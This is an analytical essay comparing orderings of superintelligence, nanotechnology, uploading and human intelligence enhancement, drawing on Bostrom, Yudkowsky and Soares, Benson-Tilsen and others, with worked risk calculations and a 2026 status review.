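Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought the first superintelligence would quickly develop molecular manufacturing and might be too powerful for anyone to oppose. Its weapons could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. The outcome would then depend on its goals, so its designers had to make it care about people from the start. If they succeeded, he expected it to stay friendly, because an AI that wants to help people has no reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. He also assumed that if superintelligence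 was possible, someone would probably build it eventually, so humanity would have to face that risk in any case. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

Bostrom did not put numbers on the two orders, but an example shows how the argument works. Suppose nanotechnology has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential disaster and AI has a 30 percent chance. If AI comes first, and a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both. Its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent, so the total risk is 37 percent. In this example, developing AI first is safer even though AI is the more dangerous technology.

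The result can change if people use the extra time to make AI safer. With nanotechnology first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the risk from AI after the delay. This is better than the 70 percent chance with AI first only if *b* is below about 22 percent. In general, if the risk from nanotechnology is *n* and the risk from AI without a delay is *a*, nanotechnology should come first only if the delay cuts the risk from AI below (*a* − *n*) ÷ (1 − *n*).

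If nanotechnology is at least as dangerous as AI, this threshold is zero or less, and no amount of preparation can make it better to have nanotechnology first. Bostrom may have believed in 2002 that nanotechnology was at least as dangerous. He listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered the ranking mainly as a starting point for discussion.

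The calculation also assumes that superintelligence removes all of the danger from nanotechnology. If half of it remained, the total risk with AI first would be 33.5 percent, and a delay would only have to cut the risk from AI below about 26 percent to be safer. The assumption is most plausible if one friendly superintelligence can stop anyone from building weapons. If rival countries each had their own AI, as Gubrud expected, they might use it to build better weapons faster.

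### State risks and step risks

In chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, but he was no longer so eager to have it soon. He distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth, comes from being in a particular situation and grows the longer people stay in it. If a danger has a 0.2 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the total risk is about 5 percent over 25 years and nearly 10 percent over 50.

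A step risk comes from a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting does not increase this risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

State risks are a reason to hurry, because a superintelligence could end many of them, but step risks are a reason to slow down if preparation helps. Bostrom judged that the step risk from AI was large and the state risks of waiting for it were fairly low. He therefore thought a later superintelligence might well be safer, since researchers would have more time to work out how to control it. Superintelligence could come late, as long as it still came before nanotechnology.

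Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the two kinds of risk mathematically. In Binder's model, people should keep waiting until the proportional yearly gain in safety falls to the yearly background risk. For example, suppose another year of work would raise the chance of a safe transition from 70 percent to 71.4 percent, a proportional gain of 2 percent. Waiting that year is worthwhile only if all other dangers together have less than about a 2 percent chance of destroying humanity during it. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be worth taking.

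*Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of the chapter for an online reading group, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei to Bostrom's low estimate of the state risks. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of any civilization spreading through space, so at least one step between a new star and such a civilization must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead, something usually stops civilizations at about humanity's stage. A superintelligence that takes over and expands is probably not the cause, since people would be able to see that too. On this argument, Bostrom should worry less about AI and more about whatever might happen before it, including dangers nobody has thought of. But the hard step may already be in the past. For example, life may almost never begin, in which case the absence of visible civilizations is no evidence of danger ahead.

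The chapter gives another reason not to want nanotechnology first. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, Bostrom thought faster computers were probably bad for safety, partly because an AI running on them could improve more suddenly. Nanotechnology would make molecular computers possible. If these raised the risk from AI from 30 to 40 percent in the earlier illustration, the total risk with nanotechnology first would rise from 37 to 46 percent. The years between the two technologies could then make AI more dangerous, however hard people worked on safety.

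### Uploading and technology coupling

In 2002 Bostrom allowed one main exception to his preferred order. He thought it might be better to develop nanotechnology first if people considered it important to reach superintelligence by uploading humans instead of building an AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. By 2014 he had doubts about promoting uploading at all.

He considered three possible advantages of uploads. People already know a lot about how human minds behave, uploads might inherit human values, and the transition to superintelligence might be slower. But nobody knows how a mind would behave once someone started altering it. A copy might be accurate enough to do useful work but not to keep the original person's values, and human values are not always kind. A slower transition would give people more time to respond, but it would also make competition between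 several powerful groups more likely.

Someone might still build an AI after uploading, so humanity would probably have to survive a second transition. Bostrom thought uploads might make the second transition safer. They would already be numerous and fast, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control it.

His other concern was what he called technology coupling, in which developing one technology tends to lead to another. To upload someone, researchers need to learn in detail how the brain processes information. Long before they could copy a whole brain, they might know enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which uses some of the brain's methods but doesn't reproduce a particular person. Such an AI could combine the drawbacks of uploading and AI, because nothing would guarantee that it had human values and its builders would only partly understand its design.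 Trying to develop uploading before AI could therefore make AI both arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building an AI directly has a 30 percent risk. Uploading has a 10 percent risk, and the AI that follows it has a 20 percent risk, lower because uploads are there to help. The total risk of the uploading route is then 28 percent. But suppose a project to develop uploading sometimes produces neuromorphic AI instead, with a risk of 40 percent. If this happens more than one time in six, the project is riskier than building AI directly. If it happens half the time, the total risk is 34 percent.

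Bostrom concluded that uploading would probably make the first transition safer, but he was unsure whether it would make the two transitions safer overall. He thought the case for promoting uploading was stronger for someone who expected uploading and AI to arrive at about the same time anyway, or who had little hope that people could learn to control an AI by themselves. Den Otter and Hanson had discussed what would happen if uploads came first, but coupling means that people who aim for uploads may not get them.

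### Whether anyone can choose the order

Bostrom's policy is useful only if people can both predict and change the order in which technologies arrive. The forecasts of Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Treder are poor evidence that people can predict it, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are. A government that speeds up AI to get it before nanotechnology might find that nanotechnology was never close, and that it gave up years of safety work for no benefit.

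However, people can influence how fast a technology develops even if they can't fix the date it arrives. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives the example of ASML, which has a near monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks another manufacturer might need well over a decade to catch up. He also thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, since a ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone. Public opposition did not end nuclear power, but it seems to have made some kinds of reactor too expensive for anyone to develop. If so, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on public attitudes, and campaigners can reduce it.

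Nielsen is more troubled by the difficulty of deciding which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. A country that feels safe behind a missile shield may be more willing to attack. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or might help governments and companies control people. Even a vaccine can be part of a weapon if an attacker has it and the victims do not. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. In Nielsen's experience, well-informed people often think the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is.

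In 2002, Bostrom argued that superintelligence would reduce the danger from nanotechnology, which made work on superintelligence a form of differential technological development. Nielsen doubts that many people would call it that today. He wonders whether the label just depends on which technology people fear most at the time, since more people worried publicly about nanotechnology in 2002 and more worry about AI now. He also points out that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. This is a good objection to the claim that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period, but a weaker one to the claim that a single friendly superintelligence could prevent attacks altogether.

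Bostrom's preference for AI before nanotechnology does not strictly depend on the two labels. It requires only a comparison of the total risk in each order, and a very dangerous technology can still belong first. But nobody can estimate the risks closely enough to make that comparison. In the first illustration, the safer order depends on whether a delay would cut the risk from AI to 20 percent or to 25 percent. Nielsen offers no replacement for the idea. He advises funders to keep reassessing which work counts as protective and to get independent opinions from people with different backgrounds.

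Other defences might also remove a danger without superintelligence. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online response to Bostrom's later work, argues that strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems. If something similar is true of nanotechnology, having superintelligence first is less of an advantage.

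### The 2026 paper on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of how long to wait before building superintelligence. In 2002 he wanted to maximize humanity's chance of avoiding an existential disaster, but here he considers only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

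His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Compared with never building it, launching it at once increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

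People could also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom gives a formula for the delay that maximizes average remaining life:

*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching immediately and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are *m*₀ and *m*₁, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the starting risk is 30 percent, the formula gives these results:

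| Yearly fall in the risk from AI | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 30% |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.1 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1% |

The best delay before launching AI is longest when safety work makes moderate progress. If the work achieves very little, people die during the delay for little gain in safety, and if it goes very well, it is soon finished. These longest delays increase with the starting risk.

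In more detailed models, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time between its completion and its full release. He expects safety work to go fastest just after completion, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means moving quickly towards AGI and then, in many cases, pausing for a few months or years before releasing it fully.

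Nanotechnology plays no part in these models. Ageing and disease have replaced it as the main reason to hurry, so the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can build an assembler. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper a "striking evolution" from the caution of his 2014 book. The paper is closer to his 2003 advice, although he then wanted speed mostly because of dangers to humanity as a whole.

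This change in whose interests count can make a large difference to how long to wait. Take the case in the table where the risk starts at 30 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and puts the risk to it from other dangers at 0.2 percent a year, should wait about 26 years instead of four and a half. Individuals in Bostrom's model die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, so waiting is far more dangerous for them than for the species. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best for humanity's future if they lower existential risk. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left that analysis for later work, which "might never get done."

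The mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a call for faster AI development. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader on the online forum LessWrong expected people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration and ignore the assumptions behind it. Bostrom says the paper does not support any particular policy by itself.

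Others want a much longer delay. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed holding off superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Even by Bostrom's formula, the best delay is about fourteen years if the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by a tenth each year. So people who disagree about how long to wait may disagree about how dangerous AI is now, as well as about whose lives to count.

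A delay helps only if people use it to reduce the risk, and Bostrom lists many ways it could increase the risk instead. Work might move to secret military projects or to less cooperative countries. A temporary pause might become permanent, or need so much enforcement that it led to a totalitarian government. If computers and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance very suddenly once the pause ended. He thinks a pause is less likely to go wrong if the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are now only a few months apart, which leaves little time for such a pause.

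## Enhancing human intelligence before building AI

Bostrom wanted AI before nanotechnology, with uploading as a possible exception. Others put biotechnology first because they think building an AI that treats people well may be too hard for anyone alive today. They believe the safest order is to raise a more intelligent generation and let it decide whether and how to build such an AI. In 1993, Vinge suggested that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than creating AI, but admitted he could not show it was safer.

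Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI safety before turning to genetics, argues that enhancing human intelligence would reduce the risk from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), posted under the name tsvibt, he uses "HIA" to mean human intelligence amplification. He starts from the fact that causing harm usually takes less understanding than helping. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, people trying to build a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each attempt, whereas people trying to build a safe one may get only one chance. Because the safe builders have to understand the problem in advance, he expects extra intelligence to help them more. He adds that if millions of brilliant scientists were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on an AI that might do it.

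The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was less sure. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a blog post, says a much smarter humanity might be wiser and more likely to make AI safe. But it also says ordinary AI research is easier than safety research to divide among many people. A sudden supply of talented researchers might therefore speed up ordinary AI research more than safety research.

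### The Uncertain Future

The institute had already built a website, The Uncertain Future, where people could calculate how enhancement would affect the date of AI. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that the best-known futurists each concentrated on one scenario, and that Kurzweil gave dates without probabilities. On their site, users entered a range of possible values and how likely each was, and the site combined the answers into a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI, up to 2070.

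The site's opening page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the forecast into four parts. Users estimated whether human-level AI was possible in principle, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, how likely a catastrophe was to interrupt the research, and how much "brain-boosting methods" might speed it up. The last part began with *Question 9*, on when reading a person's whole genome would cost less than $1,000. Further questions covered when scientists would be able to make sperm and eggs in a laboratory, how many future researchers would be conceived each year using embryo selection, and how many ordinary scientists each of these researchers could replace.

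According to *A9 Math*, the site's technical explanation, the model turned these answers into "research years". One research year is the work that 100,000 ordinary researchers do in a year. The number completed in year *T* is:

*R*(*T*) = *A*(*T*) × [1 + Σ *B*(*T* − *n*) × *E*(*T* − *n*) ÷ 100,000]

Here *B* is the number of future researchers conceived in a given year by embryo selection, and *E* is the number of ordinary scientists each can replace. The sum includes only researchers conceived at least 20 years earlier. *A* is the effect of all other enhancement methods, such as drugs, on everyone's research.

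Suppose that, from 2020, parents conceive 10,000 such researchers a year, each worth five ordinary ones, and that no other method works (*A* = 1). The pace of research stays the same until 2040. From then on, each year's new group adds half a research year to annual output, so researchers complete 1.5 research years in 2040, 2 in 2041 and 4.5 in 2046. AI would then arrive in late 2046 instead of at the start of 2060.

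The model assumes that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. This exaggerates the benefit of extra people, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. On the other hand, the site's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that enhanced researchers in the model do not speed up enhancement itself or affect the risk of catastrophe. The model also treats users' uncertainties as independent, although someone who is too optimistic about one technology is probably too optimistic about the others.

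The site forecast when AI would arrive but not whether it would be safe. In the model, selected children can only make AI arrive sooner, the effect that worried MIRI.

### Choosing among embryos

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos. The procedure adds one step to in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize eggs outside the body. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a score from the many genetic variants associated with intelligence, each of which has a tiny effect. The parents can then ask the doctor to transfer the highest-scoring embryo.

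The gain depends on how much the embryos' predicted IQs differ. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the general population. A predictor would produce that spread if it explained half of the variation in IQ, since about half of the inherited variation in a population occurs between siblings. The calculation is 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5. The average gain is this standard deviation multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo usually exceeds the average one.

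Real predictors are much weaker. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) cites one that explains a little over 12 percent of the variation. By the same calculation, that predictor's scores would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points among siblings. The last column below is based on this figure.

| Embryos to choose from | Best embryo above average (standard deviations) | Shulman and Bostrom's gain (IQ points) | Gain with a 12 percent predictor |
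|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain. The figures in the last column are probably still too high, because some of a predictor's accuracy comes from differences between families, such as the parents' education, which do not help in choosing between siblings.

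The online writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimated that even a perfect predictor based on common genetic variants could add no more than about 9 IQ points when choosing from ten embryos. With the predictors of 2016, and after allowing for abnormal embryos, failed implantations and miscarriages, Gwern expected a gain of only 0.39 points in one group of IVF patients and 0.68 in another.

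Predictors have improved since then. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay from February 2025, estimates that the best of 500 embryos would have an IQ about 12 points above that of the parents, close to the result of the calculation above. But couples having IVF normally have far fewer embryos, so the essay favours gene editing, which would change variants directly. It compares selection to tossing many sets of coins and keeping the one with the most heads, and editing to turning the coins over by hand.

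All these gains are estimates, since the first children selected using such scores are still young. Parents may also settle for less than the maximum gain because they have to consider the risk of disease as well. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight discusses why most parents do not simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

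### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

Parents could get much larger gains if scientists selected over several generations before anyone was born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* traces the current form of this idea to Shulman in 2009. It would work like this:

1. Scientists collect embryonic stem cells from several donors and read the relevant genes.
2. They turn the stem cells into sperm and eggs.
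3. They combine these to make new embryos, read the embryos' genes and keep the ones with the highest scores.
4. They turn cells from those embryos into more sperm and eggs, and repeat the third step.

After enough rounds, a doctor transfers one of the embryos to a womb. Ten human generations normally take about 250 years, but ten rounds in a laboratory might take only a few years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round would add less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten, because the useful variation gradually runs out. They thought a single round of selection would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years, but repeated selection could bring very large changes.

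Nobody knows whether the larger figures are realistic. Researchers estimate each variant's effect by comparing ordinary people, and the small benefits of hundreds of variants might not keep adding up when combined in one person. Some variants could also damage health.

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, nobody could turn human stem cells into working sperm and eggs, and this is still the main obstacle. The Uncertain Future cited a 2008 forecast from a group of experts that scientists would manage this between 2013 and 2018. Benson-Tilsen explains that the embryo will not develop properly unless the cells have the right epigenetic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Scientists do not fully understand how to produce that state.

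### The twenty-year wait

Even if the technique were ready now, the children would have to grow up. A child conceived at the start of 2027 would turn 20 in late 2047 and 25 in late 2052. Kurzweil still expects human-level AI in 2029, when the child would be one or two years old. If repeated selection takes another ten years to develop, the first researchers it produces will start work between about 2057 and 2062. In 1999, Yudkowsky gave dates with a similar delay, in which people whose brains had been modified in childhood would start contributing ten years after AI.

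Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this objection. He writes in his 2026 post *FAQ* that enhancing children would be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be more than about 80 percent sure that it will. He thinks AI has improved quickly mainly by absorbing what people have written, and is still much worse than people at forming new concepts. AI's original results in mathematics during 2026 make this argument harder to defend.

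He also argues that enhancement is worth working on even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that it will kill everyone unless enhanced people have already found a way to prevent this. Suppose also that they will find one in 50 years. Finding it in 40 years instead would save humanity if AGI arrived between those two dates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within | Chance of no AGI when a child conceived now turns 20 | Chance when the child turns 25 | Reduction in extinction risk |
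|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 34% | 26% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 11% | 6% | 1 percentage point |

The last column comes from his calculation, which for the first row is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.05. A yearly chance of 10 percent implies a 79 percent chance of AGI within 15 years. That is about as confident as he thinks it is reasonable to be, and the gain is still a percentage point. He considers that very valuable because it is a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving everyone.

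However, the calculation assumes that extra work now can bring success forward by ten years and that the enhanced researchers are certain to succeed. If their chance is one in five, the reductions fall to about 1 and 0.2 percentage points. Benson-Tilsen's best reply may be that so few people work on enhancement. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working to speed up human intelligence amplification.

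### Ways to avoid the wait

Enhancing adults would avoid the twenty-year delay, so Benson-Tilsen's survey compares ways to do that with changing the genes that children inherit. He wants many people seven standard deviations above average, an ability that would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion. He dismisses brain training and drugs already used to improve thinking as "weaksauce". These are the main methods he considers more seriously:

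| Method | Main problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing or editing a child's genes | The child has to grow up, and scientists cannot yet reliably give the cells the right epigenetic state |
| Editing genes in adult brain cells | Editing tools are hard to deliver and can damage DNA; the gain is two or three standard deviations at best |
| Linking brain areas, or two people's brains, with electrodes | Linking areas within a brain might take over a million connections, against fewer than 10,000 in current implants, and electrodes kill neurons |
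| Transplanting more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons | The surgery is risky and the new cells might not connect usefully |
| Emulating a brain on a computer | Partial success could produce a dangerous AI, and a copy might not keep human values |

Benson-Tilsen is most confident in the first. He thinks brain emulation would also work but would take longer and be very dangerous, and he is unsure whether any method for adults could produce such large gains. He estimates that if scientists could make the right cells, existing genetic data could raise a child's expected intelligence by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points, which is less than half of his target of seven. Because people vary for many other reasons, about one in 20,000 of these children would still reach seven if the usual bell curve applied at such extremes, so large numbers of parents would have to use the method.

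He doubts that methods for enhancing adults would be much quicker to develop. Researchers can already study the world's population to learn which genes affect intelligence, whereas someone testing a brain implant might wait a year to learn how well it worked in one volunteer. Animal tests could show whether an implant was safe, but not whether it would make a person more intelligent. Adult brains have also lost some of their ability to rewire themselves. Even so, he writes that he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to enhance adults.

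Others are starting to fund this work. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of project ideas that the Survival and Flourishing Fund might support, gives most space to the genetic approach. One reason is that the same technology could reduce the risk of disease, so parents and companies have a motive to develop it whatever they think about AI.

### Halting AI first

The best-known supporters of human enhancement as a response to AI are now Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted AI to be developed first. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, he and Soares argue that the problem of making a superintelligence safe is probably solvable, but that today's researchers are too easily fooled by their own ideas to solve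 it.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare such researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to make gold. Most scientists can recover from such mistakes because experiments eventually correct them, but a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone. Einstein worked out general relativity from limited evidence, long before satellites gave engineers a practical reason to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein would learn to tell when they really understood something. They also expect modestly enhanced humans to keep ordinary human motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI.

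The two men do not expect enhanced humans to win a race against AI companies. Enhanced humans might need decades to solve the problem, so the halt has to come first. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers "No" and compares the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Better links between brains and computers would not change this, since an AI could use the same information far faster.

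A halt would largely answer the objection about time, but it would have to be very long. If it began in 2027 and the first enhanced children were born in 2037, it would have to last about thirty years for the oldest to reach 20, and longer for them to do useful work. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they do not know whether the plan would succeed, and also recommend investing in other approaches. They say people who oppose human enhancement can still support a halt, because avoiding superintelligence in the next few years doesn't depend on enhancement.

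Benson-Tilsen sees enhancing human intelligence as a reason to pause AI development. A pause gives people more time, but the danger returns when it ends unless they have found a lasting solution by then. In his view, finding such a solution a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

### Objections to selecting children

Unlike an adult who agrees to an experiment on their own brain, a child cannot consent to genes that someone else chooses. Benson-Tilsen counts this as a disadvantage and suggests also choosing genes that make children exceptionally healthy, which would benefit the child but does not amount to consent.

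Some critics object to enhancing human intelligence at all. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes AI doomerism as a cover for eugenics. In the twentieth century, governments sterilized people against their will to improve what they considered the quality of the population. Benson-Tilsen wants parents to decide for themselves, with the technology available to everyone. This is an important difference, although parents might still feel forced to use the technology if they expected their children to compete with enhanced ones.

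Yudkowsky and Soares worry about giving too much power to a small group of exceptionally intelligent people. They would enhance people slowly, choose people who are visibly altruistic, and put them in a carefully designed institution. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, partly because restricting it would be unfair and probably impractical. Open access makes such precautions much harder, and he cannot rely on only well-meaning people becoming more intelligent.

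The legal obstacles depend on the method. Parents in the United States can already pay for predictions of an embryo's intelligence, but many countries ban having children from edited embryos. Repeated selection would need new rules because it involves making and discarding several generations of embryos. A group of countries could ban it while others went ahead. Benson-Tilsen expects the technology's medical uses to make restrictions easier to overcome.

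### Whether smarter people would build AI sooner

Benson-Tilsen takes seriously the danger that MIRI raised. His *HIA and X-risk part 2*, published in January 2026, distinguishes large training runs that extend known methods from "blue-sky" research into new ones. Enhancement would speed up blue-sky research more, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Governments would also find that research harder to control, since people can do some of it on ordinary computers. Persuading politicians and negotiating treaties take a lot of routine work and time, so greater intelligence may help less with regulation.

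He hopes smarter AI researchers would see the danger sooner and stop. He accepts that clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this is harder when they understand a danger clearly. If many people who were obviously more capable than today's AI researchers warned against AGI, those researchers might also find it harder to continue their work.

He supports enhancement with a version of the "reversal test", which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and their present level is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, then making them more intelligent probably would reduce it. But a critic can reject the first premise, because less intelligent people might take centuries longer to build AGI, or never build it.

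The effect of enhancing human intelligence first depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. Suppose that building AGI will take 20 more years and learning to make it safe will take 60. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, AGI arrives in 10 years and the safety work finishes in 30, so AGI still comes first. For both to finish at the same time, the researchers would have to speed up the safety work three times as much as the work on AGI. If governments had already halted work on AGI and could keep it halted, any speedup in safety research would help.

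## What arrived first: the forecasts checked against 2026

AI arrived first. By December 2026 it was doing a growing share of skilled intellectual work, while nobody had built an assembler, uploaded a person or raised a generation of genetically enhanced scientists. Whether AI already counts as AGI depends on the definition. We also need to define what counts as arrival for the other technologies, because each has made some progress towards what the futurists wanted.

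| Technology | Early milestone | Full arrival | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | One system does many kinds of skilled work with little supervision | AI does the full range of human intellectual work | Early milestone reached; full arrival disputed |
| Biotechnology | Doctors edit a patient's genes to treat a disease | Genetically enhanced people do research | Early milestone reached |
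| Molecular nanotechnology | An instrument puts single atoms or molecules where its operator wants them | A machine builds many kinds of product, including copies of itself | Early milestone reached in laboratories |
| Uploading | A computer model reproduces the behaviour of a small animal's whole brain | A computer runs a copy of a particular person's brain | Partial models of a fly's brain |

The futurists wanted to know which technology would transform the others, and AI is the first of the four to start doing so. Nanotechnology and biotechnology reached early milestones before AI did, though. Physicists at IBM were positioning single atoms in 1989, and doctors were trying gene therapy soon afterwards.

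Nanotechnology in the broad sense also came before AI. AI depends on modern chips, whose parts are only nanometres across. But Drexler and Kurzweil were forecasting a machine that could build things, which a chip cannot do.

### AI and the definition of AGI

AI agents are now ordinary consumer products. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI subscribers paying $20 a month can have an agent browse the web, send email and make purchases through their accounts.

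The strongest evidence of what AI can do comes from mathematics. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, as an example of progress that nobody can schedule. A proof would need new insight, and they took the problem's age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

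Some leading researchers still do not call this AGI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, uses a lower standard that he calls "Minimal AGI". In November, according to Digg, he gave it a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

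AI's performance is also uneven. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and the other achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the method.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 also depends on the definition. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do," and nobody has yet shown an AI that can. He also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a human character, participants picked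 it as the person 73 percent of the time. A machine therefore passed a short version of the test four years early, though Kurzweil has a bet on a much longer version.

### Where the other technologies stand

Gene therapy has begun to work the way Kurzweil hoped, but only for a few patients. *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru et al., 2025) describes the treatment of a baby whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. His doctors designed a therapy to correct his mutation and had it ready in about six months. After treatment, he could eat more protein and take less medicine. Doctors can thus repair one known fault in one organ, but intelligence depends on a very large number of genes. Parents can select embryos for predicted intelligence, but the children born this way are still young.

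Nanotechnology has had no comparable success. Placing single atoms is still slow laboratory work, and even Drexler now treats molecular factories as a longer-term prospect.

Researchers have mapped the brains of small animals but not fully emulated them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) mapped about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in a fruit fly. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons, by Bostrom's figure. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain and recorded the activity of many of the same cells while the mouse watched films. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

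In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working simulation. When they activated the simulated neurons for tasting sugar, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. But the model gives every neuron the same simple rules and leaves out hormones and learning, so it falls well short of what Hanson's method of uploading would need.

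### The dated forecasts

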